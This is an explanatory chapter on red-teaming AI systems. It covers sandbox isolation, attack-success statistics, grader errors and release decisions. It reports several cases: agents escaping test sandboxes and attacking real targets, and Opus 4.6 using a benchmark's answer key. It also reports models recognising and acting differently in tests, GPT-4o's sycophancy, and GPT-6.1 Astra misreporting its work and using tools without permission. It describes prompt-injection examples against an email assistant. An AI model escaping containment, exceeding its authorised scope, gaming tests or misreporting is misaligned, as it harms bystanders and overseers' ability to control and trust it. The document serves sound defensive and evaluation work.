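A letter to Anthropic published by US Rep. Casar's office says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, particularly because the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

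These cases can't show how often agents misbehave or whether one developer's agents are safer than another's. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 aren't directly comparable with AISI's ten out of 122, because Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, while AISI's agents all had open access. The organisations also gave the agents different tasks, and each could report only what it had looked for and found.

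### Simulated tasks and realistic ones

Academics avoid most of these dangers by testing agents in closed, simulated settings. In the university group's simulated inbox, a successful attack would do no harm. Other researchers could also rerun the test, which is impossible if it depends on a live website that changes every week. Anthropic's cyber evaluations also began in closed, simulated settings in 2025, with a set of 40 challenges.

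The drawback is that an agent may behave differently when its surroundings look fake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to see whether newer models would repeat it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A model that attacks a target it has identified as fake might not attack a real one, so the 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

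Testers can keep a test realistic without opening it to the whole internet. They can copy the websites and packages an agent needs into the closed environment, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Every permitted connection then needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox, as OpenAI's package service showed. The academic custom of publishing benchmarks also creates a risk, because an agent that gets online can look for them.

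A closed test is enough for most questions about the email assistant. AISI still allows internet access in its cyber tests, but it now requires a positive reason and is building finer controls into its ranges.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI halted and changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. It soon resumed the internal ones, but outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for longer. The outside evaluations had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause protected bystanders, but for up to 39 days Anthropic had to rely on its own tests of what the unreleased models could do.

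Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) points out that it was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI, which had stopped some of its training for two weeks.

Before restarting, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow practices that include checking the isolation before each evaluation. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

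OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed the package service from the affected research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It kept lower-risk cyber evaluations switched off until staff had reviewed them, and delayed its largest training runs. It says it is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning, and centralising its response to incidents. These measures address the failures OpenAI found, but most of the evidence that they work will have to come from later tests. The incidents also strengthened the case for letting outsiders examine a company's procedures before a model is finished.

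### Before the first run

The following procedure combines Anthropic's practices for outside testers with lessons from the other cases.

1. Write down which systems the agent may use, what it may do there and what it must leave alone. Put the limits in the prompt as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as props.
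2. Confirm that each task has a solution within those limits. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that there was none.
3. Check the isolation from inside the agent's machine before every evaluation. Someone other than the person who set it up should do this. For powerful models, Anthropic also recommends having the model itself try to escape, without internet access and under close supervision.
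4. Issue a separate key for the test, with an expiry date and a spending limit, and keep it outside the sandbox. Compare each day's use with the plan. If the plan calls for $3,000 of use a day, a charge of $29,000 should wake somebody up.
5. Monitor the test while it runs, including its network traffic. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded them that everything was simulated. A rule that blocks unlisted addresses doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.
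6. Decide in advance what ends a run, such as any contact with an unlisted address. Decide also what has to happen before a restart. Fixing the known fault isn't enough if nobody can explain how far the agent got.
7. Name one person who can stop the test at any hour and who must approve a restart. If a contractor is involved, the contract should state which company that person works for, and everyone else should know whom to call.
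8. List the outsiders the test could affect, with contact details, and warn them on the day of discovery. Tell other testers who use the same model or environment as well.

Most of the precautions for the email assistant fit on one page. The testers give their invented senders addresses at domains that internet standards reserve for examples, so the addresses can't belong to real people. Their mail server records outgoing messages without delivering them. If a message gets past the server, the testers stop, and the company's head of security decides when to resume. The setup might take one day of a ten-day engagement, and the team would need part of that day anyway to prepare accounts and logs.

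Anthropic doesn't require customers who use its models with the normal safeguards on to follow its practices, so the assistant's owner would have to adopt the procedure voluntarily. Those safeguards target cyberattacks and other misuse, and probably wouldn't stop the assistant from sending an ordinary email to the wrong person.

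## Measuring what the attacks show

A red team ends an engagement with some transcripts in which the system failed and many more in which it didn't. These can support two kinds of claim. A finding is a claim that a failure is possible, for example that a hidden instruction can make the email assistant forward private mail. A rate is a claim about how often the failure happens, for example on 3 per cent of attempts. One transcript showing the failure is enough to support a finding, but a rate depends on how the testers chose their attempts and judged which ones succeeded.

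Companies often need only a list of findings ranked by severity. If a stranger's email can make an AI assistant leak a merger document, the engineers should fix the fault whether the attack works twice in 100 attempts or 20 times. Academics usually need success rates so that they can compare attacks or models. Companies need them too when they can't remove a fault completely and have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

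Findings about AI systems are harder to interpret than findings about ordinary software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* lists three unknowns that remain after a prompt has produced a harmful response:

- **How likely it is.** Models answer partly at random, so testers may not know how often this prompt, or a similar one, would do the same again.
- **Why it occurred.** Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to explain the response or predict which other prompts would produce it.
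- **Whether it counts as harm.** People disagree about this, and settling it takes a detailed policy that covers many situations.

A traditional security flaw can usually be reproduced and explained, and its severity is easier to judge than that of an AI model's failure. Sending the same prompt to a model 50 times helps testers estimate how often it gives a particular response, but it doesn't show why the model responded that way or whether the response was harmful.

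### Per attempt or per goal

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of goals. Suppose the assistant's testers choose 50 goals, such as getting it to forward a particular message, and make 20 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, so the rate per attempt is 3 per cent. If those successes are spread over 15 goals, the rate per goal is 30 per cent. If they all come from two goals, it is 4 per cent.

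The testers could also report the success rate of a single template. If they used the same 20 attack templates on every goal, and the best one worked on six goals, its rate would be 12 per cent. The same 1,000 attempts would then have produced rates of 3, 12 and 30 per cent, all correct. The 12 per cent is probably too high as a forecast, because the testers picked the best template after seeing the results. They should try that template on new goals before relying on the figure.

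The success rate per attempt is the better guide to what happens when someone tries once. For a criminal who can keep trying, the rate per goal is more informative, but it means little unless the testers state how many attempts they allowed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

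| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a real comparison, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A study had reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreaking method and 31 per cent for an older one. The original researchers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and used software to pick the most promising, but had generated only one final response with the old method. The new method may still have been better, but these two rates couldn't show that.

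Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, then ran their own version of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The study had attributed its success to particular settings for how randomly a model chooses its words. In the new experiment, the success rate per attempt stayed at about 20 per cent under nearly all the settings, but the success rate per goal, with 49 attempts at each, rose with the randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance before a small chance on each attempt, which added up over 49 attempts.

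They also sent each harmful request to one of the models 50 times without a jailbreak. With the model's sampling set to be very random, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different grader. These models are now old, but anyone who reports a per-goal rate for a new attack should still check whether repeating the original request works just as well.

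### When attempts aren't independent

The formula can be badly wrong in either direction if its conditions don't hold.

- Some goals are harder than others. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that one goal in 100 succeeds every time and the others never do. A hundred attempts at each goal would then give a per-goal rate of 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent.
- With randomness switched off, a model should give nearly the same answer every time. A hundred repeats are then worth little more than one.
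- Testers learn from their failures, so their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than their first.
- Attempts can affect each other. A refusal early in a conversation may make later refusals more likely, and a company may block an account after several suspicious messages. Even separate runs can influence each other, as in the AISI incident.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by starting each attempt in a fresh session and reporting results for each goal separately. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, it's better to show how the success rate rose with the number of attempts than to calculate it from the formula.

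### What finding nothing shows

The hypothetical 15-day engagement allowed 30 attempts for each combination of harm and language. If the attempts for one combination were random and none caused a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. At a rate of exactly 10 per cent, testers would see no failures in 30 attempts about 4 per cent of the time.

When a test finds no failures, the result is usually expressed as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. This is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. For n attempts, it is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large.

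| Random attempts, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 100 | About 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 |

Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 clean attempts. A short manual engagement can't make that many, however skilled the testers are.

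The bound applies only if the testers draw their attempts at random from the situations they want to make a claim about. If they take 300 emails at random from the inboxes of customers who agreed to help, and the assistant handles them all safely, the bound covers similar emails to similar customers.

Red teamers instead choose attacks that they expect to succeed. If 30 such attacks all fail, the system's failure rate on ordinary mail is probably far below 10 per cent, because ordinary mail is much less hostile. But a criminal might later use an attack that resembles none of the 30 and works nine times out of ten. The 3/n bound is not useful in either case. Thirty rewordings of one idea are also closer to one attempt than to 30. When hand-picked attacks all fail, it is more honest to report the effort spent on them, as AISI does with its expert hours.

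### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the assistant really fails in 2 per cent of cases. A model grades its outputs, catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe outputs. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The grader labels about 95 per cent of the outputs correctly, but its flags give a failure rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. Of its 67 flags, 49 (73 per cent) are wrong, because safe outputs are so much more common than failures that a small error rate on them produces most of the flags.

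The reported rate equals the share of failures caught times the true rate, plus the share of safe outputs wrongly flagged times the rest. Testers who know both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2 per cent. But when failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 6 per cent, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of about 0.8 per cent, and if it were 4 per cent, 3.1 per cent. Checking 200 safe outputs by hand wouldn't reliably distinguish these cases. It would be better to read all 67 flagged outputs, which might take an afternoon, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed failures.

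Grading errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a grader correctly grades 80 per cent of the outputs from each. Yet the measured attack success rate is 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other. This could happen if the grader caught 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of safe outputs on the first system, but caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 30 per cent on the second. Its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is the same for both systems.

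Graders can disagree enough to reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. The study also reports that both graders often classed one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

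### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the two rates should be worth comparing. Their example is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. More data would not make that comparison fair. Comparing a per-goal rate with 392 attempts to a rate with one attempt has the same problem.

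The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate should accurately measure what the testers say it measures. An inaccurate grader or a badly chosen list of requests can break this condition. One widely used study had 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported that a jailbreak succeeded with two OpenAI models on over 80 per cent of the requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

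Comparing categories of harm within one test is risky for a similar reason. If a model fails on 40 per cent of the fraud requests and 10 per cent of the hate speech requests, it may be weaker on fraud, or whoever wrote the list may have made the fraud requests harder to refuse. The comparison would make more sense if both sets came from real users' requests.

Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains its new model on a public benchmark, that benchmark no longer measures the same thing. A fair comparison may even need different procedures. For example, to compare an assistant's safety in English and French, testers need the same definition of harm but different messages, and perhaps different graders.

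Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what counts as success, the population of goals and the attacker's resources before testing. Testers should also check that answering each request would be harmful, and report the grader's errors separately for each system or attack.

Their strictest demand is for a defined population of goals, which is hard to meet when the concern is a deliberate attacker, because nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks. They accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" and isn't meant to measure anything, which seems the right way to treat most of what a company's red team finds. But the company should meet their conditions when it claims that version 2 of the assistant is safer than version 1. It could test both versions on the same 50 goals, with 20 attempts at each goal, and hand-check the grader on both. It should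 also allow fresh attacks on both versions, because the engineers may have fixed version 2 against only the old ones.

### The second DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, a year after volunteers attacked several chatbots at DEF CON, the organisers held a second exercise that required stronger evidence. Participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET (2024) reports that they had to prove their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, which described how the model and its safeguards should behave.

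*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize money. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure, which could have been a fluke, instead of evidence that the model failed systematically.

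Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is usually enough. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced single jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying for those at the end of that day. One security engineer objected to the judges' standard at first, then learned to meet it. He won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

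The software recorded every prompt and response, which prevented participants from submitting only their successes. This was probably the most useful part of the design, because a success rate is unreliable if testers can choose which attempts to count. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. The software also didn't let participants label outputs by hand, and McGregor and colleagues think adding that feature would have improved the evaluations more than any other change.

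Evidence of how often a problem occurred couldn't settle every dispute, because the judges had to decide whether an answer was harmful when that depended on the user's intentions, or when the answer would be illegal in one country and normal in another. They also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a problem, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many of the reports' results therefore might not apply to OLMo with the filter connected differently.

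Defining a flaw as a violation of the model card also had a drawback. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. In response, the organisers left the model unchanged and revised the model card to say that OLMo wasn't meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this substantially reduces the chance of harm among responsible users, but they give no evidence that users read model cards.

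The higher standard suits claims about how a model generally behaves, but not the most serious faults. If a single email gets a model to leak private mail, the company should investigate without waiting for statistics. To show that the problem is systematic, a tester could then write 30 new emails that use the same type of attack, send each one ten times and count every result. Sending the original email 300 times would show only how reliably that email works.

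### Models that recognise tests

The calculations above are useful only if the system behaves during a test as it does with real users. Leading models can often distinguish tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts from both and asked 12 models to identify which were tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family.

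The margin of error in these scores is hard to estimate. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic. The judgments also depended on which model had written a transcript, independently of whether it was a test.

Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they haven't tested. What models mention on their own is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The two bounds can be far apart. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, though it had mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

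Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. These results make it unlikely that models show recognition only when researchers ask about it.

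Researchers agree less on whether recognising a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight models in which the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers. Other work summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

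A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Recognizing a test can also inflate a capability score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

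Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by how well they hold up if a model behaves differently when tested. A finding that a model can do something still holds, because a model that leaked private mail in a test can leak it. A measured rate becomes less reliable, and a claim that the rate is below some limit can be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases, below a limit of 10 per cent. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, a figure assumed for illustration rather than measured, the model schemes in 25 per cent of cases in real use.

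The problem is probably more serious for tests of a model's own tendencies than for tests of jailbreaks. A criminal's jailbreak looks much like a tester's, so a model that responds cautiously to the tester may respond just as cautiously to the criminal. When the test is whether a model will sabotage its developer's research, how real the surroundings look can affect its behavior more.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results. A red team can also run the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks real. The email assistant might recognise a test because the invented senders' addresses use reserved example domains. The testers could repeat the attacks using ordinary-looking domains that the company owns, which would still protect strangers. Suppose the assistant fails 3 times out of 300 with the example domains and 12 times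 out of 300 with the ordinary ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The testers should report both rates, because the average of 2.5 per cent would understate how often the assistant failed in the more realistic setting.

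## From findings to the release decision

A red team's findings only protect people if someone acts on them. When the team reports that the email assistant can leak private mail, others have to confirm the fault and then either fix it or accept it, usually with a launch date approaching. Research papers rarely cover this stage, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with testers and from companies' own accounts.

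### What happens to a finding

Suppose a tester sends the assistant an invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant forwards a private test message to a stranger.

A second tester should first try to reproduce the failure by sending the same invoice to the same build in, say, 20 fresh sessions. If the message leaks in seven of them, the engineers can easily reproduce the fault themselves. If it never leaks again, the team should still keep the transcript, because the failure may be rare. The report needs to include the build version, the filter settings and the whole conversation, because nobody can tell later whether a fix worked without them.

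The team then ranks the findings by severity. Potential harm should count for more than frequency, so a rare leak of private mail ranks above an awkward phrase that appears in half of all drafts. No one whose bonus depends on the launch date should do the ranking.

Each finding also needs an owner. At Microsoft, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. Testers can criticise a fix freely because they didn't make it. But the leak involves the model, the software that feeds it the invoice and the rules on sending mail. If three groups of engineers share responsibility for the fix, each can wait for the others, so it's better to give one named engineer the job and a deadline.

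After the repair, the testers attack again. Whoever is in charge of the release then has to decide whether to release the product, restrict it, delay it or accept the remaining risk. For the assistant, the decisions might look like this:

| Finding | Result after the repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction forwards private mail | The assistant now asks before writing to a new address; no leaks without approval in 300 new attempts | Release, if the restriction in the next row applies |
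| Users approve harmful actions after repeated requests | 9 of 20 test users still approved the wrong email | Restrict: launch with drafts only, and no sending |
| An attachment gives access to the company's servers | The new attachment reader works, but nobody has attacked it yet | Delay the launch by a week |
| The assistant reveals the names of its tools | No repair | Accept until the next version |

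Whoever makes the release decision has to read the findings together, because the fix for the first fault depends on users reading approval requests, and the second finding is that many users do not read them.

Developers of the largest models use the same options. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI planned to restrict a version with fewer refusals on cybersecurity to a small group of approved users. Earlier that year, it had delayed a large reinforcement learning training run until new safety and security requirements were in place. It restarted the run on 28 August.

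### Why one patch is rarely enough

The engineers could try to fix the leak with a filter that recognises the invoice's hidden sentence. The original email would then fail in all 20 sessions, but other emails using the same type of attack might still work. To check, the testers write 30 new emails of that type and send each one ten times. Suppose these leaked private mail in 60 of 300 attempts before the patch and in 54 afterwards. The patch would then have blocked the original email but barely reduced the system's weakness to this type of attack.

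A stronger repair limits what the assistant can do even when an attack on the model succeeds, but it may also make the product worse. A filter that blocks every message containing an instruction would block "please forward this to Maria", a request people want an email assistant to handle. So the second test should include a few hundred ordinary emails as well as attacks.

Developers need to repeat old attacks as well as try new ones, because a change made for some other reason can bring an old weakness back. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then ran its newest automated attackers to see whether the model's improvements held. During work on GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests.

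An incident can also become a permanent test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built an evaluation of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a good use of a failure, but OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it built both the test and the new model, so a zero is weaker evidence about situations that don't resemble the incident.

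A simple model shows why repeated rounds of testing reduce the number of weaknesses but don't eliminate them. Suppose a product has 40 weaknesses. Each round of testing finds half of those that remain, engineers properly repair 80 per cent of what the testers find, and the repairs introduce two new weaknesses. The total falls from 40 to 26, then to about 18, 13 and 10. It levels off at five, where each round removes two weaknesses and adds two. Real progress would probably slow down sooner, since testers find the easy faults first. One of the eight lessons in the Microsoft paper is that securing AI systems will never be complete.

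If findings fall from 20 in the first round to six in the fourth, the product may have improved, or the testers may have run out of ideas. Bringing in a new tester for the last round is an easy way to find out which.

### Interviews with 17 testers in China

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied how organisations treat red teamers and their findings. They interviewed 17 people in China. Eight worked at technology companies, two at contractors that test other organisations' systems, and two on government projects, while five were university researchers. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

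Eleven interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before public release. By then, any serious finding means expensive rework. One contract tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

The other contract tester had attacked a weather prediction system. His team fabricated disaster warnings and found a way to pause the sensors linked to the system. The system's leaders first thought the fake warnings might be good for promoting the product on social media, but later they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it. The conversation might have been much easier if a team had found the flaw during design.

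These are the study's most striking stories, but they may describe the same project. Both men talked about false weather alerts, each described a red team of six, and Ren and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others.

Other interviewees faced limits on what they could look for. One worked on a bot that writes comments under social media posts. He and three colleagues each monitored a different list of keywords, and they discussed only what was on the lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. A keyword list is easy to check and produces a clear result for a regulator, but it would miss a reply that encourages a suicidal person in words that aren't on the list.

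An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and that the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience. Her company therefore aimed to be "the second least" compliant, so that regulators would notice another company instead. This is one employee's account, but many companies would recognise the reasoning. If regulators punish only the worst offender, a company gains little from doing much better than that.

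A tester of an AI therapy product said that when people trying it out showed signs of distress, the company offered them a face-to-face conversation and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. He described this as a duty to the people helping with the test.

Eleven of the interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they said were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. A few used AI for narrower tasks, including a contract tester who had ChatGPT rewrite one piece of misinformation many ways so that his small team had enough material to pressure the defenders. The distrust could also reflect which tools the interviewees had access to, since developers with far more computing power routinely use automated attacks in testing.

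Red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in the architecture has to persuade the people who designed it, and they may influence whether she gets a job.

The work also put a strain on testers. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and testers comforted one another or kept quiet. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because men had complained that it affected their lives outside work, and had assigned any new female red teamers to it too. This is unfair, and it could also affect the results, because exhausted testers are more likely to miss things and a team that keeps losing people has to relearn how the product fails.

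### How the university testers differed

Ren and colleagues asked interviewees from companies and universities the same questions, which allows a few direct comparisons. University researchers usually chose risks themselves, based on their own expertise or earlier papers. Company and contract testers took direction from managers' checklists, clients, developers' hints or unusually aggressive users the company had recruited. Ren and colleagues describe the academic work as more systematic and more concerned with ethics, and the industry work as narrower and more constrained.

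Two university researchers said testers like them reported findings directly to the regulators responsible for the models. Company testers largely avoided this, which makes sense if their employer wants to escape attention.

Being close to the developers also had drawbacks. A university researcher thought that company testers who know how a model was trained look for faults where the training suggests they should be, and become less creative. The manager of the expert on the government chatbot told the team to use its imagination and skip any attack already described online, since the engineers would already have fixed those. That instruction encourages new ideas, but it also means the team doesn't check whether the known attacks still work.

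The study can't show how common any of this is. All 17 participants worked in one country, where rules on political content probably make keyword lists more important than elsewhere. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so few can have seen many releases from start to finish. The study relies on their accounts of their own work and doesn't include those of the bosses they criticised. A manager might remember the hint about letting the defenders win as a request to stop repeating attacks that had already demonstrated a weakness.

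Still, pressure on testers to find less is neither new nor unique to China. The umpires at the Japanese navy's war game before Midway faced it too. The interviews are best read as a list of things that can go wrong, which any company can compare with its own practice.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt "off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

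The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change rewarded the model in training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced model designers talk to the new version, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. But some of the designers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance,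 but the company did not require a sycophancy evaluation before release.

OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' judgment alone, but launched it because users had responded well. It now says that was "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

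The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then judged it by measures of approval, including the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Users who enjoy flattery would therefore approve of it in both training and testing.

The testers' unease was also hard to act on because it reached the decision-makers as "slightly off", which isn't a finding anyone can reproduce, rank or give to an engineer. The testers could, for example, have written 40 conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, run them on both versions, and asked people who didn't know which version was which to mark whether the model went along with the user. If the old version had agreed in nine cases and the new one in 22, the decision-makers could have weighed that difference against the favourable metrics. The work might have taken a day or two.

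Investigating the testers' doubts about this update would have taken little work, and delaying a routine update by two days would have harmed OpenAI much less than publicly withdrawing it. This is easier to see in hindsight. Expert testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, though OpenAI doesn't report how often, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little.

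OpenAI said it would change its process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Its blocking evaluations had previously covered mostly harm by malicious users. OpenAI also promised a test for sycophancy before deployment, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial with users for some releases, and a description of known limitations with each update. Its account is unusually candid, but omits who made the decision, how many testers had objected and whether they could have appealed.

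### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release

Seventeen months later, OpenAI's tests did stop a release. On 28 September 2026, the company announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

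Jain described the decision as a trade-off between a model that stops to ask at every difficulty, which is safe but lazy, and one that pushes through every difficulty and may do things nobody authorised. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) also quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never planned to release.

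The decision shows that testing can stop a release. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had led a company to withhold a model. But outsiders can learn little about how OpenAI reached this decision. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name them. OpenAI's public explanations gave no scores or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed badly or narrowly. One of the two evaluations might have been the one based on the Hugging Face incident, on which the previous Astra had scored zero, but nothing public confirms this.

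It's also unclear how much the circumstances influenced the decision. OpenAI had spent weeks disclosing break-ins by its agents, and another incident involving a newly released model would have been very damaging. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by shelving the model, since customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and the company kept the underlying base model for later versions. The stated reasons may still have been true, but the case is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model it badly needed to sell.

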